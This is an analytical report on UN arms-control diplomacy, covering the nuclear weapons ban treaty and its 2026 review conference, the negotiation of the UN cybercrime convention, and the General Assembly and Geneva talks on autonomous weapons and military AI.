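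The opponents boycotted the talks. The absentees included North Korea, despite its earlier vote, and many allies of the nuclear powers (UN News, *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2017). The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, because its parliament had pressed the government to go. The remaining governments finished the text in about four weeks of meetings, and 122 of them voted for it on 7 July 2017. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained (Zatat and Lederer, *More than 120 nations adopt treaty to ban nuclear weapons*, 2017).

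On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join it and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary international law. The statement was meant to secure the exemption that customary law gives states that persistently object to a new rule while it is forming.

### The terms, the parties and the first review

The treaty forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not host another country's weapons or help anyone else do what the treaty prohibits. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms, but it must take its weapons off operational status at once and, within 60 days, submit a plan to eliminate them (treaty text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The parties have set a ten-year deadline for destroying the weapons,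 which they can extend by up to five years, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. The treaty leaves it to the parties to designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the plan. No nuclear-armed state has applied to join, so they have had little reason to do this quickly.

The treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed in October 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. It now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The Assembly's president called this a majority of the world's countries, which is true only if signatories are included. The parties alone are far fewer than the 122 states that voted for the text. The parties include South Africa, which dismantled its own bombs, and Kazakhstan, which gave up the weapons it inherited from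 the Soviet Union.

The first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa presiding. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also made the treaty's 15-member scientific advisory group permanent (Perera, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, 2026). *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reposts ICAN's account, reports the highest turnout of any meeting under the treaty and a plan to recruit more members. Agreement was easier than it would have been if nuclear-armed states had taken part, because every state with a vote already accepted the ban.

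### The landmine and cluster munition precedents

The European Leadership Network describes the parties' strategy as strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons first among non-nuclear states and those that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The argument is that as more of these states come to see the weapons as unacceptable, owning them will bring less prestige and more political trouble, allies will refuse to host them, and banks will stop financing the companies that make them.

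Supporters draw confidence from two treaties that governments negotiated outside the UN. In 1996, consensus-based talks in Geneva produced only partial restrictions on landmines. Canada invited every government that wanted a total ban to negotiate one within about a year, and 122 signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008. China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

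Both treaties still changed a good deal. Parties to the landmine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and trade in landmines has almost ended. The stigma created by the cluster munition ban also affected a company in the United States, which has not joined the treaty. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, partly because the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

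War has since weakened both bans. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, had accepted the stigma against landmines but left the landmine treaty after deciding that they needed the weapons. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty for the same reason.

The comparison between landmines and nuclear weapons is even weaker. Many large producers and former users of landmines, including Britain, France and Italy, joined the landmine ban, so it began removing weapons in its first years. Armies could also replace mines with other weapons, whereas the nine nuclear-armed states see no substitute for their arsenals, which they regard as protection against invasion or nuclear attack.

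### Arsenals, investors and allies since 2017

The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 14,900 in 2017 to about 12,200, mostly because the United States and Russia kept dismantling retired warheads. Stockpiles available for military use, which are the better measure, rose from about 9,400 to about 9,600 by 2025. China's arsenal more than doubled over those years, from about 270 warheads to at least 600. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their forces. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

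Leaders still speak against nuclear weapons while building them. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026), citing ICAN, reports that at a November 2026 summit with the American and Russian presidents, President Xi said the weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". Asagiri notes that Xi had said much the same in 2017. If stigma affected China's policy, the first sign would probably be slower construction, but construction has not slowed.

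Investors have responded more. ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund and one of the largest in Europe, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons producers. ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace group, counted 306 financial institutions with substantial investments in these companies in their 2022 report and 260 in their 2025 report. But the value of the remaining investors' shares and bonds rose to more than $500 billion, and several European funds have relaxed their rules on arms makers since Russia invaded Ukraine. Divestment also puts limited pressure on these companies, because governments pay for nuclear weapons out of taxes and other investors buy the shares that are sold.

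American allies have debated the treaty without joining it. Germany and several others attended the first meeting of the parties in 2022 as observers. The German delegate said that joining would "collide with our membership in NATO", according to Arms Control Today's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*. Germany did not attend the 2025 meeting. Finland and Sweden also observed the 2022 meeting and have since joined NATO. Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to join the treaty when it was in government. It took office in 2022 and has not joined, although Australia has stopped voting against the treaty at the UN.

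Japan declined even to observe the treaty's review conference, though the influence of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki should make it the easiest ally to persuade. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said in November 2026 that observing would "send the wrong message", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). Hiroshima's mayor objected. Asagiri reports that the government is also considering an emergency exception to its long-standing rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. Fear of Russia and China has influenced these governments' decisions more than the treaty has.

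### Help for people the weapons have harmed

The treaty may do more good through Articles 6 and 7, which require parties to help people in their territory who have been harmed by nuclear weapons, clean up contaminated land and assist each other in doing so. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested, have led this work. Brown (2026), in *Defining Success at the First Review Conference*, treats the work as a key test of the treaty's progress. She warned before the conference that relying on feasibility studies and open-ended discussions could let governments put it off indefinitely.

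The conference only partly met that test. Governments set up a voluntary mechanism for cooperation and assistance but deferred an international trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Perera reports that they gave the question to a committee. The delay is not new, since governments had already taken decisions on the fund in March 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025).

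Money is the obstacle because the states that carried out most of the tests have not joined the treaty and owe nothing under it. Some act on their own. Perera notes that France's National Assembly voted on 1 December 2026 to reform compensation for victims of French tests. But France has had a compensation law since 2010, and victims in French Polynesia had campaigned to widen it, so the ban treaty was at most one influence among several.

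### What the critics say, and the replies

The critics' main complaint is that the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. The three Western nuclear powers predicted this in 2017, arguing that a ban could not work unless it dealt with the security fears behind deterrence. Supporters answer that norms take decades to form and that the nuclear powers' behaviour suggests the treaty worries them. In October 2020, as the treaty neared its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified and urged them to withdraw. It probably would not have done so if it believed the treaty was as pointless as it claimed. But the letter shows only that the United States feared the treaty's effect on its allies and its reputation, not that the treaty would lead to disarmament.

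A harder objection to answer is that stigma works through elections, newspapers, shareholders and courts, so it puts more pressure on Britain or the Netherlands than on Russia or North Korea. If it succeeded only in democracies, it could leave them weaker against governments that ignored it. Supporters reply that authoritarian governments also care about their standing in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most of the treaty's parties are. Xi's language gives this some support, but China's construction programme suggests that the effect is small.

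There is little evidence for critics' further claim that the treaty strains the NPT by giving dissatisfied governments a rival forum. The NPT's review conferences ended without agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026, but the first failure came two years before the ban treaty existed. Asagiri attributes the 2026 failure partly to a dispute between the United States and Iran. No state has left the NPT in favour of the ban treaty. The fourth revised draft at the 2026 conference still mentioned the ban, according to the United Nations, although Inter Press Service (2026) found that parties seldom acknowledged it.

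### A ban on some AI systems by states that build none

If 120 countries without leading AI developers agreed to ban a class of AI systems, such as those that can improve themselves without human control, the ban would not bind the United States or China. Both governments could also announce, as the three Western nuclear powers did in 2017, that it would never become customary law for them.

However, such a ban could put more pressure on AI developers than the nuclear ban puts on weapons makers. Companies that build warheads sell them only to their own governments, while AI companies sell worldwide and increasingly build data centres abroad. Parties could refuse to buy from a company that built banned systems, or bar it from using data centres on their territory. Textron's experience suggests that a company may drop a product that is no longer worth the trouble. Leading AI developers have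 far more to gain from their most capable systems than Textron had from cluster munitions, so a boycott would have to cover large markets.

A ban could copy the nuclear treaty's rule against helping others, which would forbid parties to supply equipment for banned systems. That rule would have real force if the Netherlands joined, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban, because of its commitments to NATO. Japan and South Korea, which supply other essentials for making chips, boycotted the nuclear talks and also rely on American protection. The governments with the most leverage over AI developers would therefore be among the hardest to recruit.

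A stigma would also be hard to build before anything had gone wrong. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and landmines could point to survivors, photographs and hospitals. Campaigners for a ban on an AI system that nobody had yet built would have to rely on experts' warnings, which the companies could dispute. Governments would also need to define what they were banning. Landmines are easy to recognise, but deciding whether a model belongs to a banned class may take tests that only its developer can run. Negotiators who had never built such a system, working without the developers' governments, could easily define the class badly.

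An early ban could still be useful if an accident or a change of government later made a leading power willing to accept limits. The nuclear treaty lets a state join first and disarm on an agreed schedule, a rule that would be worth copying. But governments would need to design the inspections before anyone asked to join, since neither leading power is likely to stop on trust.

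## Cybercrime, from a divided vote to an agreed treaty

The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks on banning their weapons. In December 2019, the Assembly voted to draft a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed and the United States and its allies opposed. These opponents joined the negotiations anyway, kept most of the provisions they feared out of the text, and let the Assembly adopt the treaty without a vote five years later.

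The UN Convention against Cybercrime had 96 signatories by early December 2026, including nearly half of the governments that had voted against starting the talks. Only three states have ratified it, and the United States has not signed.

### Russia's alternative to the Budapest Convention

A cybercrime treaty already existed. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states best known for its human rights court, concluded the Budapest Convention in 2001. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'* (2026), 82 countries have joined, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria. Russia helped to prepare the convention but was the only Council member that never signed it. A former Council official says Russia's representatives misread one article as a threat to their country's sovereignty.

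China and India have not joined either. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) explain in *From Budapest to Hanoi* that many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America regard the Budapest Convention as a European treaty that does not represent them. Russia appealed to that resentment. It presented its own draft in 2016 at a St Petersburg forum for heads of security agencies, held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB, and brought a version to the UN in 2017.

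Russia first won support for a more modest resolution in 2018, by 85 votes to 55 in committee. New America's *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018) found that governments favouring an open internet voted no, while nearly all those favouring state control voted yes. The UN General Assembly approved the mandate for a treaty on 27 December 2019, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions, according to its voting record, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019).

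Before the vote, the American deputy ambassador said that governments did not agree on the need for a treaty and that drafting one would "stifle global efforts" against cybercrime, according to Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treaty to combat cybercrime* (2019). She and the European Union also pointed out that a UN expert group was already studying whether a treaty was needed. Russia's early text alarmed them because it covered extremism and terrorism in vague terms that a government could use against its critics.

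### The rules of the negotiation

The 60 opponents could not stop the talks, but they helped change how the negotiating committee would work. In May 2021 Russia brought a resolution on procedure to the Assembly, based on a text it had discussed with the United States. The United States objected that Russia was rushing the vote while consultations continued.

Under the draft, the committee would seek consensus and, if that failed, follow the Assembly's rules, so that no single country could block a decision. Those rules would have let a simple majority decide most questions. Brazil proposed requiring two thirds of the states present and voting whenever consensus failed, and the Assembly agreed by 88 votes to 42. In 2019, opponents of the mandate had cast 43 per cent of the votes for or against it. That share would lose under a simple majority but could block a proposal under Brazil's rule.

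Britain proposed the other important change, which was to remove any one state's power under the Russian draft to veto the participation of a particular non-governmental group. The amendment passed by 82 votes to 33. Russia and China had wanted different terms, but the Assembly then adopted the whole resolution without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*.

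Negotiators worked out earlier UN crime treaties largely in private. In the cybercrime talks, companies and rights groups circulated papers, spoke at some sessions and lobbied delegates in the corridors.

### What the opponents won and lost

The talks began in 2022, and the session meant to conclude them ended in February 2024 without agreement. Delegations from 155 states returned to New York that summer. On 8 August the committee's Algerian chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, proposed adopting the text by consensus, and Iran objected to several provisions. The committee then voted on whether to delete them. UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records seven votes, all of which Iran lost. Four of them were:

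| Provision | What it does | For deletion | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Bars reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 14(3) | Lets states narrow the offence of child sexual abuse material, for example to material about real people | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Article 24 | Requires safeguards, such as independent review, when police use the treaty's powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
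| Article 40(22) | Lets a state refuse help if a request seems meant to punish someone for their race, religion or political opinions, among other grounds | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia voted to delete all four. The committee then approved the whole text without a vote, and the Assembly did the same on 24 December 2024.

The opponents also kept the treaty's list of crimes short. Most can only be committed using a computer, such as breaking into a system or interfering with data. Exceptions include online child abuse and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The treaty omits the extremism and subversion offences that Russia proposed.

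The opponents had much less success in limiting the sharing of electronic evidence. Parties must give their police powers to preserve stored data, order companies to hand it over and intercept communications. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one punishable by at least four years in prison. Police everywhere, including in democracies, need electronic evidence. Canada and New Zealand led an attempt to restrict cooperation to the crimes listed in the treaty, but *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), a policy brief funded by the British government, reports that most governments had wanted the wide scope from early on.

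Walker and Oliveira also criticise the provisions for reviewing how states apply the treaty as weak and non-binding. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the future conference of parties, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups.

### Who has signed

Seventy-two states signed the convention at the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. GI-TOC, the research group that published Walker and Oliveira's brief, expected the 40 ratifications needed for entry into force to come fairly soon. More than a year later, there were three, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

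A comparison of the 2019 vote with the list of signatories in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that 44 of the 79 supporters and 28 of the 60 opponents had signed by October 2026. Among the opponents, Australia, France and the United Kingdom signed in Hanoi, and Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway followed between June and September 2026. Those that had not signed by October included Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026, and states can accede after that.

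Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention. Qatar did so on the condition that Articles 14 to 16 do not bind it, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law and its national values. These articles cover child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images, which are among the crimes supporters most often cite to justify the treaty. Russia also plans to attach reservations. Meduza reported in August that the Russian government would send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026.

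The American absence reduces the treaty's practical value more than any other country's absence, because most of the data that foreign police want is stored in the United States. One organisation that works on transnational crime, quoted by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, predicted that without American participation "the treaty's operational value will be close to zero". That is probably too pessimistic, since signatories could still exchange data held on their own territory. The United States can keep working with other countries under the Budapest Convention, so it loses little by waiting.

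### Objections and replies

Critics worry most about the definition of a serious crime, because each state sets its own prison terms. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison could ask another party for the critic's messages. Article 40(22) allows the other government to refuse but does not require it to. The safeguard therefore works when the request goes to a government that objects to political persecution, but does little for an exile whose data is in a country on good terms with the government making the request.

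EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that most of the investigative powers are mandatory while each state decides how to apply the safeguards. Access Now (2024), another digital rights group, feared that governments could use the treaty to undo two decades of law on privacy and human rights. The UN's human rights office had asked negotiators to name the relevant human rights treaties in the text, but they did not. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a paper from a Washington think tank, warns that Russia could use the treaty to press the United States into helping with repression.

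Technology companies opposed the treaty for some of the same reasons, and also worried about their own legal position. Security researchers find weaknesses by probing systems, and the treaty acknowledges their work without clearly exempting them from prosecution. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that a government could conceivably treat a platform's removal of posts as criminal interference with data. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led the industry's Cybersecurity Tech Accord delegation, told the Lawfare podcast that governments could not expect much cooperation from companies that had warned them the text would make things worse.

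The treaty's defenders reply that its safeguards are stronger than those in the UN's earlier conventions on organised crime and corruption, and that many developing countries lack basic powers to investigate cybercrime. The Council of Europe, which has no obvious reason to favour a rival to its own Budapest Convention, called the text "largely consistent" with that convention. CircleID's *A collision between tech policy and foreign policy* argues that complaints from American companies help America's adversaries portray the US position as self-interested, and that joining may be the least harmful course.

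Both sides describe the treaty fairly accurately. It resembles the Budapest Convention, but its likely members include more governments that imprison people for what they say. How much abuse it enables will depend on which states ratify it and how readily they grant each other's requests.

### A second chance for Russia

The 2024 compromise also left Russia a way to pursue its original aims. In the resolution adopting the convention, the General Assembly told the committee to negotiate a supplementary protocol that could add further crimes. The committee will hold its first session on the protocol in Vienna in January 2027.

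*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from Russia and China. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, and arms and drug trafficking, with a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that use computers and cause substantial harm. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information made with AI, and to make some service providers liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

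The EU, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom want evidence of a gap before anyone adds a crime. Britain's test is whether the convention is insufficient and other international agreements leave the problem uncovered. These governments have time, because the convention's conference cannot consider adopting a protocol until at least 60 states are parties. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo doubt that Russia can win enough support, but expect Western governments will have to work hard to stop it.

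### Voluntary norms for what states do themselves

The cybercrime convention is aimed at criminals and does little about hacking by governments, for which the Assembly has relied on voluntary norms. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 norms. Under these norms, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. They should also not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and should help each other prosecute criminals. In December 2015 the Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote that called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

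On the same day, 23 December, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with that attack and with NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Russia denies responsibility. In 2024 American agencies and their allies accused China of hiding in the networks of American power, water and transport companies so it could disrupt them in a conflict. China denies this. Attacks on Iranian steel plants and fuel stations since 2021 are widely attributed to Israel, which has not confirmed a role.

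The norms do not clearly prohibit much of this conduct. The norm on critical infrastructure covers intentionally damaging activity that violates a state's obligations under international law, so gaining access to a power company's network without using it may not count as a breach. Governments that blame another state for an attack often cite the norms, and some have imposed sanctions on individual hackers. These sanctions are small compared with the import bans that the United States threatened over driftnets, and a government can plausibly deny a cyberattack for years.

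The United States and its allies also opposed a Russian proposal on cybersecurity. In December 2018 the Assembly created a working group on the subject, open to all members, by 119 votes to 46 with 14 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, 2018). The United States and the EU countries voted against it but then took part. In 2021 the group reaffirmed the 2015 norms by consensus, and Russia did not get the binding treaty it wanted. The norms have survived a serious diplomatic split, though there is little sign that they have stopped an attack.

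### What opposing and then negotiating achieved

The votes of August 2024 show how much the opponents' participation mattered. Of the 94 votes that saved Article 14(3), 54 came from states that had opposed the mandate in 2019. Without them, the vote would have been 51 to 40 for deletion, enough to remove the paragraph under a simple majority but not under the two-thirds rule. The other three provisions in the table would have survived without the opponents' votes, but they might never have reached the draft. Canada proposed Article 6(2), and New Zealand proposed Article 40(22).

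Negotiating also had a drawback, because Western participation helped turn a Russian project that 60 states had rejected into a widely supported treaty that includes the broad evidence sharing critics fear. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) credits the democracies with removing the worst proposed crimes but finds it shocking that they would support the result. A government that has spent years improving a text may find it hard to reject, and 28 of the original opponents have signed. But taking part did not oblige anyone to sign, as the American position shows.

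A boycott made more sense for the nuclear powers, because a ban on their weapons could not bind them without their consent. A cybercrime treaty can affect countries that don't join, since their companies hold data and employ staff in countries that do. Opponents of the cybercrime treaty therefore had more to lose by staying out of the negotiations.

Conditions also favoured the opponents. The 2019 mandate set the subject of the treaty but not the crimes it would cover, and the opponents secured a two-thirds rule before substantive talks began. They also held much of the data supporters wanted to reach. Governments that dislike a mandate can copy the opponents' first step, settling the decision rule early, and those wary of the Russian-drafted AI resolution of November 2026 may want to do so. This would help less in talks where the opponents had nothing the majority needed, or where the mandate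 already fixed the outcome.

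## Autonomous weapons, large majorities and no treaty mandate

The General Assembly started work on a cybercrime treaty in 2019 with 79 votes in favor. From 2023 to 2025 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year with about twice as many votes, but none of these resolutions called for treaty negotiations, and the Assembly has not started any. Each time, the majority left the drafting to a group in Geneva, where any one of 128 governments can block a decision.

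The Geneva group agreed on a text in September 2026. In November the governments that oversee the group allowed two more years to turn the text into an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

### What an autonomous weapon is

Autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. After a soldier switches the weapon on, its sensors collect images, heat readings or radio signals, and its software compares them with a stored description of a target. The weapon strikes when it finds a match. The soldier may not know what it will hit, or when or where. With an ordinary remote-controlled drone, a person picks each target on a screen.

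Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, and Israel's Harpy drone has hunted for radar transmitters since the 1990s. Few governments object to a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea. Governments worry more about weapons that choose people as targets, or that search a town for hours. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military gain, which a commander can hardly do without knowing what the weapon will strike.

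Many weapons are hard to classify as autonomous or not. In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so manufacturers add software that steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Under the Red Cross definition, the drone is autonomous if the software can pick another target when it loses the first, but not if it can only pursue the target the pilot picked. The two kinds of drone may look identical from outside and differ only in a software setting.

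### Why the talks are in Geneva

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an umbrella treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned them before any army had used them in battle, and many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons originally hoped to do the same.

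The convention's other attraction is that its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But its parties decide by consensus, which is why governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions left to negotiate elsewhere, without the main military powers.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its work moved slowly until November 2023, when the parties gave it the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group could write down what an agreement might contain but could not decide whether it would be a treaty, a declaration or something weaker.

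The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a single draft, the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that took that view by August 2026, 66 of them parties to the convention. But the diplomacy around the draft was often perfunctory. Reaching Critical Will reports that the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes.

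### The Assembly's votes since 2023

Supporters turned to the General Assembly because they were impatient with the talks in Geneva. Austria has been one of the main sponsors of the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first, in 2023, expressed concern about an arms race and about the weapons reaching armed groups, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 the Assembly ordered informal consultations, to be held in New York the following year, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. These gave more than 60 UN members outside the Geneva convention a chance to take part. In 2025 the Assembly called on the Geneva parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations".

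The vote counts below are for the full Assembly. They come from its voting records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024), and from a UN press release on the 2025 session, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| | 22 December 2023 | 2 December 2024 | 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 152 | 166 | 164 |
| Against | 4 | 3 | 6 |
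| Abstaining | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Abstained | For, or did not vote |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |

The total for 2023 is lower partly because 26 states did not vote that day. The First Committee, which votes on each text some weeks earlier, gives a steadier comparison, and support there has stayed about the same. The committee approved the first resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions (CADE, *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). The count was 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).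 In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The United States has changed its position most, voting yes twice under President Biden and no under President Trump, even though the 2025 text still left the drafting to Geneva, where the United States has a veto. Russia has opposed every resolution in the full Assembly. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate called the Geneva convention the best platform and said taking the issue to other forums would be counterproductive, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

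Some countries' votes shifted with the war in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all supported the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. By December 2025 only Poland still abstained. All of them except Romania have also left the landmine treaty, or moved to leave it, because of the threat from Russia. Their abstentions suggest that a ban on autonomous weapons would have trouble attracting the countries closest to Russia if Russia did not join.

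The large majority includes countries with advanced arms industries, such as Britain, France and South Korea, which all voted yes in 2024. But they were voting for consultations and reports. None of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025 would have required a government to stop developing or buying anything, so the totals are weak evidence of how many countries would support a binding ban.

### Votes on nuclear command and military AI

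In December 2025 the Assembly adopted two further resolutions on the military use of AI. One dealt with the systems through which leaders receive warnings of a nuclear attack and pass on orders to launch. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China, India and Pakistan did not. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which makes their opposition awkward. President Biden and President Xi made a similar statement in November 2024. Besides the decision to launch, the resolution covered communications and other supporting systems, where armed forces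 expect AI to be useful. Even so, the vote shows that a government may refuse in the Assembly something close to what it has already promised elsewhere.

The other resolution asked governments to meet informally in Geneva to exchange views on military AI in general. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against and 5 states abstaining. China and India had voted for it in the First Committee. China abstained on the autonomous weapons text, which looked ahead to negotiations, but supported this one, which asked only for discussion.

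### The text of September 2026

The Geneva group finished its work in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced, before the text was public, that 128 countries had agreed.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, later set out its contents at the preparatory meeting:

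- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, meant to stay useful as the technology changes
- a statement that the laws of war apply to these weapons
- a requirement of human control and judgement, to the extent needed to obey those laws, with some detail on how people should exercise it
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the principle that its users must be able to understand its likely effects
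- measures on responsibility and accountability

In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". It is an achievement in one respect, because after more than a decade the governments that build the weapons and those that want to restrict them share a description of what they are arguing about. Definitions had been a serious obstacle. In a 2022 paper, for example, China described the weapons it found unacceptable as ones that nobody could switch off and that could learn beyond human expectations, a description that covers almost no weapon an army would want to buy.

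Austria's delegate, however, said that the result was well below expectations, that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The group could only recommend that the parties endorse the text, without prejudice to later discussions, so no government had accepted a new duty.

States at the same meeting largely disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Britain praised the consensus and wanted a new mandate that would preserve it. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and spoke of the weapons' advantages. It accepted that humans should control them but held that each state should decide how, so a rule on those terms would let every army approve its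 own practice.

### Five days in November

The convention's Review Conference, held about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia delayed the start by objecting to observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. It was never settled, and the parties spent the week in informal sessions without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, as Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

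Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the parties launch negotiations. The United States favoured a slower track of five years' work towards a non-binding result. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), an Austrian news report, listed India, Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of binding rules.

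The parties reached a compromise on Saturday 21 November, a day late, after talks that ran through the last night. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Rauf said that the parties dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence, and chose "elaborate" over "negotiate".

The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than it seems. The Assembly also told its cybercrime committee to "elaborate" a text, and that committee produced a treaty. But the cybercrime mandate called for a convention and allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The Geneva mandate calls only for an "instrument", which could be a political declaration, and any party can block its adoption. This still goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the group may now write the instrument itself, not just its elements.

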